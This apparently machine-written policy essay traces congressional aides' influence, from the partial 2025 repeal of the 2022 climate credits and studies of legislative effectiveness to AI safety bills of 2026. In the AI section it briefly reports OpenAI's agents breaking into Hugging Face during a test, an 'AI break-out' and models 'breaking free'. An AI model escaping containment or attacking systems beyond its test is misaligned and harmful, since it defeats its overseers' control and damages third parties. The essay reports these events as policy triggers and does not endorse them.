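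But Wyckoff had studied the effects of climate change on forests since the 1990s, so he did not have to learn the subject on the job as Weiss had. His largest proposal also failed, and he said that aides to Schumer and Biden had steered the process. The people closest to the final negotiation had mostly been in Congress longer: Petrella about 14 years, Deveny about 11, and Renae Black, Manchin's committee staff director, nine. Leaders tend to give such jobs to people they have known for years, so this does not prove that tenure made them better negotiators.

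Camila Thorndike, an aide to Senator Bernie Sanders, wanted direct pay for households too, so that people who owed little tax could get help with rooftop solar panels. She organised aides in other offices, who persuaded their senators to sign a letter to Schumer and Wyden. The provision got into a Senate draft but not the final law. Her methods were much like Wyckoff's, and both aides worked for committed senators, so a profile of Wyckoff alone makes persistence look more reliable than it was.

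### Where the aides went

Wyckoff left for Minnesota's state government in March 2023. By then Republicans had won the House, and the Senate seemed unlikely to do much on climate. Petrella joined Microsoft that spring. DeGraff cleared out his office on Christmas Eve 2022 and later worked at Vanderbilt and Harvard. By June 2024 Deveny had founded a consulting firm, Climate Vision. Unruh Cohen went to Biden's Council on Environmental Quality and returned to Congress in January 2025 as staff director for the Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee.

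By the time Republicans set out to repeal the law, she was the only one of the five still working in Congress. She worked for the minority on a committee that does not write tax law. Keeping the other four would probably have made little difference to the votes, but more of the people defending the credits would have known how each one worked and who had asked for it.

### What the 2025 budget law repealed

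President Donald Trump signed the repeal on July 4, 2025, as part of a large tax and spending law. Republicans, who wanted savings to help pay for tax cuts, had passed this law through reconciliation too. The two papers the Congressional Research Service published that December and the IRS's *FAQs for modification of sections 25C, 25D, 25E, 30C, 30D, 45L, 45W* (2025) describe the changes to the main credits.

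| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Ended it for vehicles acquired after September 30, 2025 |
| Home efficiency improvements, home solar panels | Ended it after December 31, 2025 |
| Vehicle chargers, new efficient homes | Ended it after June 30, 2026 |
| New wind and solar plants | Kept it only if construction began before July 5, 2026, or the plant produces power before January 1, 2028 |
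| Hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction from 2033 to 2028 |
| Factories for clean energy parts | Kept it, but phased out wind parts sooner and added coal for steelmaking |
| Other new plants without emissions, such as nuclear | Kept the full credit if construction begins before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it |
| Carbon capture | Kept it and paid more for carbon that companies reuse |
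| Clean fuels | Extended it from 2027 to 2029, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel |

The law also restricted many of the surviving credits for recipients with certain foreign ties. People who buy an electric car or put solar panels on a house today get no federal credit. Developers who start building a wind or solar farm now must have it producing power by the end of 2027 to get one.

Congress's tax estimators expected that ending the three vehicle credits would save about $190 billion by 2034, and ending the two home credits about $99 billion more, according to the Congressional Research Service. The factory credit's projected cost fell by roughly half. Deveny had called the wind and solar credits the "workhorse" of the 2022 law for cutting emissions, so the repeal reduced the law's climate benefits more than the number of surviving credits suggests.

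### Did design for durability work?

Supporters had hoped that factories and jobs would protect the law. In August 2023 Danielle Deiseroth, a pollster who had worked on the campaign for the law, told Canary Media that many of its projects were in places whose legislators had voted against it. She predicted that the law would become much harder to undo once the companies were part of local life, as had happened with Obama's health care law.

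Emily Domenech, a former adviser to two Republican speakers of the House, made a more accurate forecast on the CSIS podcast in June 2024. She expected Republicans to repeal only parts of the law. She said credits for electric vehicles would be an easy target, wind and solar might lose their extra support, and hydrogen was at risk. She thought credits for manufacturing, nuclear power and carbon capture would be safer because Republicans had long favoured them. She also warned that legislators would weigh each energy credit against tax cuts for other businesses, a choice that climate specialists tended to overlook.

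The results fit her account better than Deiseroth's. Local investment did offer some protection. Battery factories kept their credit, but electric car buyers lost theirs, so the factories may now have fewer customers. Taxpayers for Common Sense reported that several moderate senators got their colleagues to drop a new tax on wind and solar plants. But an amendment to keep the credit for home improvements failed 49 to 51, according to the *Summary of Select Energy Provisions in the Senate-Passed Budget Reconciliation Bill* from Sen. Shaheen's office. Homeowners live in every state, but they had no trade association comparable to those of the nuclear and biofuel industries.

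Money the government had already committed was safest from the repeal. The 2022 law gave $10 billion to one credit for factories and industrial projects, and officials had awarded all of it by January 2025. The repeal was not expected to reduce that spending. Wind and solar plants that began construction before 2025 also kept their older credits. DeGraff had argued for passing laws early so that voters could see the benefits. Speed also helped protect the money, because signed awards were harder to undo than promises for 2030.

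The Byrd rule, which had restricted the 2022 law, later protected parts of it from repeal. In June 2025 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, found that Republicans could not use reconciliation to repeal the legal authority for many of the programmes created in 2022. E&E News' *Parliamentarian rules against IRA, permitting provisions in megabill* reported that they could still take back money that agencies had not yet committed. Some programmes therefore remain in law with little or no money. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian rejects EV rule repeal, permitting provision* (2025) noted that a later Congress could fund them again. An aide who wants to revive one will need an appropriation but not new legal authority.

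The law's design therefore saved only part of it. Republicans were able to cut the rest without Democratic votes by using the same procedure Democrats had used to pass the law on their own.

### Goffman and the agency route

Joseph Goffman spent much of this period trying to limit emissions without Congress. He stayed at the EPA until 2017 and helped write the Clean Power Plan, its 2015 rule for power plants. Reilly (2021), in *Meet the man tasked with carrying out Biden’s air agenda*, recalled that an earlier profile had called Goffman the "law whisperer" for finding new authority in the Clean Air Act.

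The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, before it took effect, and the first Trump administration replaced it with a weaker rule. An appeals court threw out the replacement in January 2021, and Goffman returned to run the EPA's air office under Biden. But in June 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court rejected part of Goffman's reading of the act, though he knew it as well as almost anyone. The Court ruled that the act did not let the agency set limits by requiring a nationwide shift from coal to cleaner sources, and that Congress would have had to grant such a power clearly.

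The agency's later rules depended on who was president. In 2025 Republicans tried to use their budget bill to repeal Biden's limits on pollution from cars, but MacDonough ruled that the repeal would need 60 votes. The EPA did not need Congress to repeal limits, and in February 2026 it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on those gases from vehicles. It repealed those limits as well. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court.

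## What studies find about experienced staff and the passage of bills

Weiss, Rydell, Levine and Goffman are on record mainly because proposals they worked on came to a vote. Researchers can reduce this selection bias by collecting payroll records and bills for hundreds of congressional offices, including those that achieved little. Their results suggest that aides strongly affect how many bills an office produces. The evidence that long service adds to this effect is weaker and comes mostly from House members' personal staff, whereas most aides in the nuclear and climate cases worked in the Senate or for committees.

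### The legislative effectiveness score

Several of these studies use the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which the political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman created to measure how far a member's own bills get in a two-year Congress. The score covers five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the House and becoming law. Commemorative bills count least, substantive ones more, and those both substantive and significant most. The average member scores 1.

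Suppose a House has three members, and a substantive bill is worth 5 points and a significant one 10. Member A sponsors one significant bill, which becomes law. Member B sponsors two substantive bills, both of which get a committee hearing but go no further. Member C sponsors nothing but persuades A to add a section to the successful bill.

| Stage | A's points | B's points | A's share of the total |
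|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Action in committee | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Action beyond committee | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Passed the House | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Became law | 10 | 0 | 100% |

A's share averages 80 percent over the five stages and B's 20 percent. Multiplying these shares by the number of members makes the average score 1, and gives A a score of 2.4 and B 0.6. C scores zero despite having written part of the law.

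The score covers only the bills that members sponsor, though the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Being an Effective Lawmaker* (2022) acknowledges that they do other valuable work. Nunn and Lugar would have received no credit for their 1991 amendment, because they attached it to another bill. The sponsor of the House bill would have received the credit for the 1978 nuclear export law, although the Senate had replaced the bill's entire text. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series* describes members still getting their language into must-pass bills such as the defense authorization. The score also gives no credit for treaties or for stopping a bill.

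Volden and Wiseman found that counting amendments made little difference to their general findings about which kinds of members are effective. This supports their averages over hundreds of members, but it doesn't show that their measure is accurate for a single case like Nunn-Lugar.

### Do experienced aides get more bills through?

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman, 2018) is the most direct study of experience. It compares the total years that each House member's legislative aides had worked in Congress with the member's legislative effectiveness score, using 3,391 observations from 1997 to 2013. It also looks separately at the longest-serving legislative aide in each office, using data from after 2000.

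| Members | Change in score with five more years of combined staff experience | Change with five more years for the longest-serving aide |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 3%, not statistically significant | 17% |
| Committee chairs | 14% | 36% |
| Members who are not chairs | no clear effect | 14% |
| First-term members | 11% | not estimated |

Chairs score 4.66 on average, so a 14 percent rise adds about 0.7 points. One point roughly equals one more major bill enacted. Offices that spent more on legislative staff or had more of them did no better.

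The two columns exaggerate the advantage of having one veteran, because five more years is a small difference in a whole staff's combined experience but a large one for a single aide. If each measure instead rises by one standard deviation, a common gauge of how much offices differ, the score rises by about 4 percent for combined experience and 10 percent for the longest-serving aide. The veteran still seems to matter more, but by a factor of about two instead of six.

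The results also come from aides with much shorter careers than Weiss's or Levine's. In 2013 and 2014, the longest-serving legislative aide in an average office had seven years of experience, and fewer than a quarter of members had an aide with ten years, so it isn't safe to extend the estimate to an aide with thirty years.

### Do good aides make effective members, or follow them?

A member who is good at passing laws may attract capable aides more easily, and aides may stay longer in an office where their work is more likely to become law. Staff experience and legislative success would then be correlated even if experience had no effect.

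For most of their estimates, Crosson and colleagues addressed this objection by comparing members only with themselves in other terms of office. This removes the effect of anything permanent about a member, such as talent or a lasting interest in legislation. They wrote that this approach "fully counters" the objection, but it does not rule out causes that change over time. For example, a member who becomes absorbed in energy policy might sponsor more energy bills and also work harder to keep an energy aide.

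The results for first-term members lack even this protection, because a member has only one first term and the researchers had to compare different people. New members who hire experienced aides may care more about legislation than those who bring in campaign workers. Matt Salmon of Arizona, one of the study's examples, hired an aide with more than a dozen years in Congress and scored about twice the first-term average. The researchers called him a freshman, but he had already served three terms in the House, from 1995 to 2001, so his own experience may also have contributed to his score.

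A sudden change in 1995 offers a better test because members did not choose it. The new Republican majority stopped legislative service organizations, which were groups of House members with shared staff, from directly using official House resources. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that the leaders of these groups became less effective afterwards, even after researchers allowed for party standing and positions of influence. Members had not dismissed these aides for poor work, so poor staff work is less likely to explain the decline. However, the result does not show whether losing a veteran does more harm than losing a newcomer.

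### Following aides from one office to another

In *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) tested whether members who had employed the same aide had more similar effectiveness scores and voting records than their party, seniority, districts and other traits would predict. Using data from 1997 to 2010, they linked two members if a senior aide, such as a chief of staff or legislative director, had worked for both within about six years. A second version also included policy aides.

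The similarities were small. When the members linked to an office through senior aides had scores one point higher, the model predicted a score only 0.04 points higher for that office. Including policy aides made this association too weak to distinguish from zero. Members who had shared policy or senior aides voted slightly more alike, but senior aides alone made no detectable difference to voting. Party and district explained nearly all of the variation in votes. Fewer than 50 of almost 13,000 senior and policy aides had worked for members of both parties, so the study provides little evidence about the cross-party work that nuclear treaties needed.

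Similar members might also hire similar people, so Montgomery and Nyhan ran two checks. They repeated the analysis with junior aides who were unlikely to influence legislation, and with senior aides who would not move between two offices until a later Congress. If the original result only reflected similar members hiring similar aides, these links should have predicted similar effectiveness too. Neither did so reliably, but the estimate for future moves was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the original one. The researchers advised caution about treating the original link as entirely causal.

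*Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) has a stronger design. It uses House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which include about 2,800 aides who changed offices. If the new office produces more bills after an aide arrives and the old one produces fewer, the aide was probably productive. With enough moves, the researchers could separate the aides' contributions from the representatives'.

Kao and Ji estimated that staff account for about 40 percent of the difference in the number of bills produced by high-producing and low-producing offices. If the high-producing half of offices produced ten more bills every three months than the rest, about four of those ten would be due to staff. The main estimates ranged from 37 to 49 percent. When Kao and Ji included aides who had never changed offices, the figure rose to 63 percent.

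They also checked whether output had begun to change before an aide moved, as it might if busy offices were recruiting aides whose work was already improving. They found no such trend; output changed in the quarter when the aide arrived. This does not rule out a sudden cause, such as a member who plans a burst of legislation and hires someone to write it. To address that possibility, they used a set of moves that included some partly caused by members' election defeats. The resulting estimate was even higher, but so imprecise that they treated it only as a rough check.

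The study measures output generously, crediting an office with every bill that its representative sponsors or joins as an original cosponsor, an average of about 16 a quarter. Many of these bills never advance, and signing another member's bill takes much less work than drafting one. For the effectiveness score, which gives more weight to important bills and to bills that advance further, the staff share varied from 29 to 60 percent depending on the method. The study is therefore good evidence that aides affect the volume of legislation, but weaker evidence about their effect on important laws.

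### The missing return to experience

Kao and Ji found that representatives became more productive with time in Congress, producing about twice as much after ten terms as newcomers did. Kao and Ji detected no such gain for aides, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out one almost as large. The longest staff career in their summary figures is nine and a half years, so they could not test whether an aide in their twentieth year knows things that an aide in their fifth does not.

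This finding is less at odds with the earlier study than it seems, because Crosson and colleagues also found no clear benefit from combined staff experience for the average member. Kao and Ji measured something different, so their work has no close counterpart to the earlier result for the longest-serving aide. An aide who has learned how to get a bill out of committee may not produce more bills.

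Promotion could also hide some of the benefit of experience, because experienced aides often become managers, as Weiss did before he hired Rydell. Kao and Ji found that aides in most legislative jobs contributed three to four times as much to an office's bills as those in other jobs, but that a chief of staff contributed only about a third as much.

Kao and Ji also found that aides had no lasting effect on an office's output after they left. Montgomery and Nyhan had assumed that an aide who moves has a lasting effect on the old office and also influences the new one. If the newer result is right, similarity between offices linked by an aide's move probably comes from continued contact or from similar members hiring similar aides.

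### Committee staff and Price's two types

All three studies of aides' careers in the House left out committee staff. In *The Institution's Knowledge* (2023), Emily Cottle Ommundsen, a former director of operations for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, compared the average experience of Senate committees' staff with a new measure of committee productivity. Committees with more experienced senior aides were more productive, while those with more experienced junior aides were less productive.

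She advised committee leaders to look for long experience when hiring senior staff but not when filling general and administrative posts. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Meet our Graduate Affiliates* describes the result for senior aides as a correlation, which is a safer reading because a busy committee may keep its senior people by giving them rewarding work. Similarly, long-serving junior aides may be those who were never promoted. Her finding is still the one that applies most closely to Weiss and Levine, who spent most of their careers in senior committee posts.

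Committee aides also differ in how they see the job. In 1971 David Price, a political scientist who had worked for a senator, distinguished "professionals" from "entrepreneurs". Professionals offer neutral expertise and help legislators decide questions that others have raised. Entrepreneurs look for problems that a committee could take up, and they promote their own solutions. In the book that followed, Price traced 13 bills through three Senate committees in 1965 and 1966 (Buell 1974, *Book Reviews*).

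Weiss was an entrepreneur, and Rydell acted as one when he noticed that American law had no definition of a nuclear weapon. Levine was closer to the professional type in his work for the Intelligence Committee, because senators of both parties relied on his treaty assessments. His later post with an arms control group shows that a professional can have strong views. Goffman fits both types because he promoted permit trading from outside Congress and supplied technical knowledge inside it.

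Experience probably helps entrepreneurs and professionals in different ways. An entrepreneur learns which senators to approach and when, and the effectiveness score may reflect this if the sponsor's bills advance. A professional gets better at judging evidence and spotting errors, and may do the most good by persuading a senator to drop a bad clause, which would not raise anyone's score. The 2018 study of nuclear staff did measure knowledge, but only by having aides rate their own.

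### After the two years are over

The effectiveness score does not depend on what a law achieves or how long it lasts. The 1978 export law and the 1990 acid rain law would both count as successes for their sponsors, although the acid rain law came much closer to achieving its aim. The 2022 climate law would count in full for the Congress that passed it, and the 2025 law that repealed much of it would also count as a success.

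The work aides do in a quiet decade to prepare for later legislation is even harder to see in these data. An aide who updates a failed bill and has the sponsor reintroduce it adds a little to the sponsor's score for that Congress. If a different member puts the same text into law ten years later, that member gets the credit. Researchers could look for such cases by matching the wording of new laws with old bills, then using employment records to see which aides had worked on the subject throughout, but none of these studies did. Kao and Ji followed an aide's old office for only about a year after the move and counted only the bills that office produced. If someone elsewhere later revived the aide's draft, the new office would get the credit under their method.

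## 2023 to 2026: staff working on AI risk, and which earlier conditions hold for them

The payroll records that Kao and Ji studied end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congress took up AI as a major subject the following year. Leonard Weiss worked on nuclear proliferation for 23 years while attention to it rose and fell, and no aide has yet had time to do the same for AI risk.

AI is not in a period of low attention either, so staff who work on it are closer to Weiss's position in 1976, two years after India's test, than to his years in the minority after 1980. So far the evidence covers what they are preparing while people are paying attention. Whether that work would hold up if attention faded depends on the same conditions that helped or hindered earlier staff.

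### How attention rose

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, wanted a comprehensive AI law that both parties could support, but Congress did not pass one. In February 2024 House leaders from both parties set up a task force led by two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu. That December the task force reported that it was unreasonable to expect Congress to act immediately, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*.

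The AI bills that got past introduction dealt mostly with other harms. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The Act requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including ones made with AI. The Senate had passed another bill on sexual deepfakes, and the House had passed a package that included rules on children's use of chatbots. Dozens of other bills had only been introduced.

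Some legislators already worried about much larger dangers. At a House roundtable on April 16, 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked invited experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible limits in time. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Dave Min, 2026) describes members of both parties worrying about Mythos, a new Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking.

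That July, during an OpenAI test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Legislators reacted within weeks. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to a pending bill and have a committee vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a closed briefing with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack.

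The break-in was only one cause of the activity that followed. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report that his resignation was the main reason Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune began negotiating a safety bill. The break-in and the resignation, which came within three months of each other, moved AI risk into the stage Downs called alarmed discovery, but by early December Congress had not passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models.

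### The federal bills and the state laws

Before the break-in, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte's office presented it as a text for comment on June 4 in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and obtain a form of outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, a step called preemption.

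The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and more than 200 state legislators signed a letter against preempting state laws.

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It would cover "frontier" developers, meaning companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their duties would depend on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

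| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | any | any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk plan, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

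Under the new bill, the Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The bill also narrowed the preemption to cover only new state rules on reporting, auditing and disclosure of catastrophic risks. King reports in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

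When the sponsors announced the bill, they cited an AI break-out that week, but most of the bill's ideas came from the June draft. House leaders sent it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further step by early September. If Congress does not enact the bill by January 3, 2027, when the present Congress ends, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In September LaCasse reported that Sanders was planning a bill to ban companies from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to pause AI development more broadly. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it that month as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. With so little of this Congress left, the bill mostly serves to get people used to the idea, which Kingdon called softening up.

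The annual defense bill was also unfinished. The House passed its version in July by 216 to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Senate's version had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

For now, the binding rules written for frontier developers come mainly from states. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with the safety of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets these three laws and similar ones, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California has since added two more laws, as LaCasse reported in September. One requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models,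 and the other requires a register of AI auditors by 2029.

### What is known about the aides

The FRONTIER Act's text, summary and legislative record list six sponsors but no aides. When the House task force reported in 2024, Lieu thanked its staff for "tremendous" work without naming anyone (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). LaCasse's account of Sanders's plans doesn't mention any aides either.

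In May 2026 an industry nonprofit, the ITI Institute, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Sludge's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) lists among them senior counsels for the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, and the legislative directors for Lieu and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. The aides returned four days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill. A bill that long must have been almost complete by then, so the trip probably changed little in it. But the trip does show that industry has access to the aides who will handle the next version.

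In 2023, while Schumer's effort was under way, Axios profiled aides, some of whom had long careers in Congress. Michael Kuiken, Schumer's national security adviser, had held that post for more than six years after more than twelve on the Armed Services Committee's staff. Dan Cheever had worked for Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, since Young was in the House, according to Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023). Their years in Congress do not show how long they had studied AI.

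Kiri Wagstaff's case is better documented. She had a doctorate in computer science and had worked on machine learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for 19 years when she joined the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, as a science fellow in 2023. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes how she developed a bill to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do. Kelly and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced it in July 2024, near the end of her fellowship. It did not pass, but the sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education. Her work continued after she left because somebody else took over the text. Weiss also came as a fellow with a technical doctorate, but he stayed to do that work himself.

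None of this shows how long the drafters of the 2026 bills have worked on AI. Such details often become public late, as they did for the climate bills of 2010 and 2022.

### Sponsors and committees

AI staff can find a sponsor more easily than Weiss or Rydell could. Members have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes AI as a source of political power. Casar expects it to be a decisive issue in the 2028 presidential election.

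These incentives will weaken if voters lose interest. Nunn and Lugar kept returning to missile bases long after most voters had forgotten the programme. Obernolte comes closest to similar commitment, since he chairs the House subcommittee on research and technology, led the 2024 task force and wrote both versions of the 2026 bill. But that work spans less than three years, and House members face election every two years.

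He has also lacked his own party leaders' backing. When House leaders tried to override state AI laws in late 2025, they did it without him. *The Hill Republican who could get deal* (2026) quotes technology lobbyists who saw little sign that the leadership wanted the compromise he was working on, though his spokesman played this down. Glenn, by contrast, had his committee chairman's backing from the start.

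Divided jurisdiction is a clearer weakness. In a May 2026 guide for aides, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists eight Senate and seven House committees with a role in AI. Commerce oversees the agency that sets technical standards, Banking and Foreign Affairs deal with export controls, Armed Services with military uses, and Judiciary with liability and civil rights. Only three Senate committees handled the 1978 nuclear export law, and they took months to agree.

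Having so many committees gives an aide more than one chance. If one chair refuses to hold a hearing, another may agree. Hawley, for example, could take up the Hugging Face attack through a subcommittee on disaster management. In June the House Science Committee approved an AI security bill 29 to 0, according to a statement by the committee's Republicans. But a major bill needs agreement from several committees, and each has its own staff to persuade.

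Some House Democrats have proposed a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents. In September Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, was reportedly open to creating one if his party won the chamber in November. Other Democrats who already sat on committees that oversee AI were the likely obstacle. A select committee like Ana Unruh Cohen's climate committee could keep a specialist staff together, but other committees would still have to write the laws.

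### The yearly defense bill

The defense bill gives staff who work on AI a predictable opportunity, and they have used it. The act for 2024 set up a prize competition for watermarking AI-generated content and a programme to reward people who find flaws in the Pentagon's AI. The act for 2026 created a team to assess AI models and a steering committee on the future of AI whose work includes reducing risks. According to Wagstaff, none of the AI provisions in the acts for 2024 and 2025 amounted to regulation.

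Congress can give orders to the Pentagon much more easily than to a private developer. The armed services committees have authority over the Pentagon, while rules for companies belong to Commerce, Judiciary or Energy and Commerce. Nunn and Aspin's plan met a similar objection in 1991.

Aides who want weaker rules use the same opportunity. In 2025 Cruz failed to get a ban on state AI rules into the Republicans' tax and spending law, and House leaders then failed to attach one to the defense bill. In 2026 senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption could improve safety if it let rival companies agree on precautions, or harm competition if it let them agree on much else, and an aide might have only a few days to work out which. A long-serving specialist may do as much good by spotting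 a harmful clause in time as by adding a useful one.

The close House vote in July is another reason for caution. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than six decades, but when a bill has a four-vote margin, its managers have little reason to accept an amendment that could lose them support.

### Outside analysis and contacts across parties

Staff working on AI risk have plenty of usable text to draw on. The FRONTIER Act defines a risk plan in exactly the same words as California law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Their definitions of a frontier model are nearly identical. A Harvard study gave the Nunn-Lugar amendment its statement of the problem in 1991, while a state legislature supplied some of the FRONTIER Act's operative clauses.

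King traces the licensed verifiers to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They suggested that governments set the safety goals and license private regulators to compete in meeting them. The idea reached the bill three years later, which is about as long as one would expect from Kingdon's account.

But one of the bill's two originators works for a company it would regulate. Ashton Carter and his Harvard team had nothing comparable to gain from the Nunn-Lugar law. The problem is common in AI policy. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, points out that an industry body founded by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the 2024 task force report. Praise from companies does not make the report wrong, and some of them may know best what is technically feasible. But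 an aide needs to know enough to judge whether a rule that a company calls unworkable is only inconvenient for it.

Contacts across parties look better for AI than they did for climate after 2009. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have jointly promoted licensing for advanced AI. Klobuchar was negotiating with two Republicans, including the majority leader.

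The quick Democratic opposition to the June draft showed how limited such contacts can be. The main dispute was over whether the states or Washington should regulate AI, and it divided Republicans as well. It resembled the acid rain dispute, in which a legislator's state often mattered more than party. Patient staff work is more useful in such a dispute than in a purely partisan one, because an aide can look for wording that meets both sides' concerns. The narrower preemption clause in July is an example, though King credits the two sponsors' offices and no one can yet say which aides proposed it.

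### Executive support

The Trump administration has been active on AI but has not supported Congress's safety bills as George H. W. Bush supported acid rain trading. In December 2025 it issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with its aim of American dominance in AI. In March 2026 it published a framework for legislation. *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that lobbyists then said they would spend more of their time on Congress, and it quotes a former Republican aide who is now a lobbyist.

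The executive branch has also dealt with developers directly. It drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before their wide release and shared the outline with a handful of companies in August. By September, according to LaCasse, more than two dozen safety advocates from left and right had asked the administration to publish the details, and a nonprofit had sued to obtain them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House worked with companies on undisclosed safety measures after the Hugging Face attack, and that legislators complained its strategy was "ad-hoc".

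This could help or hurt the FRONTIER Act. The bill would write emergency powers for the Commerce Department into law, but it would also make those powers the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. The department would have to state its reasons, accept court review and report to Congress. An administration that already deals with companies informally may see little benefit in accepting these limits. The Nunn-Lugar amendment passed while the White House took no public position, but Bush was willing to sign it. If the president vetoed an AI bill, it would need two-thirds of both chambers to become law.

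### A threshold that ages

Even a well-drafted AI bill can go out of date faster than any of the earlier nuclear or climate texts, as thresholds based on training computation show. Legislators cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is, so they use the number of arithmetic operations in its training as a proxy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any later training.

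Two trends then change what the 10²⁶-operation threshold covers. Computation gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to reach it. Training methods also improve, so a model with the same abilities needs fewer operations. Suppose that in 2026 a model capable of carrying out a catastrophic cyberattack takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better methods cut this by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2026 and that the price falls by 30 percent a year. These rates are illustrative, and the actual ones may be higher or lower.

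| Year | Operations to train the dangerous model | Cost of training it | Covered at 10²⁶? | Operations that $40 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | $400 million | Yes | 0.40 × 10²⁶ |
| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | $93 million | Yes | 0.57 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 0.44 × 10²⁶ | $22 million | No | 0.82 × 10²⁶ |
| 2029 | 0.15 × 10²⁶ | $5 million | No | 1.17 × 10²⁶ |

In 2026 only a company with $400 million to spend can build the dangerous model, and the law covers that company. By 2028 a company with $40 million can build the model without being covered, and still have computing power left over. The law applies to that company only in 2029, and only if it spends its whole budget on one much larger model. That year, anyone who wants just the dangerous abilities can get them for $5 million and stay far below the law's threshold.

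The sponsors' bill requires the Commerce Department to review the threshold at least every two years and set it at the level that best captures models posing catastrophic risk, taking more efficient training into account. But the department may only raise the threshold. In the example, officials reviewing it in 2028 would find a dangerous model trained with 0.44 × 10²⁶ operations and could not lower the threshold to cover it.

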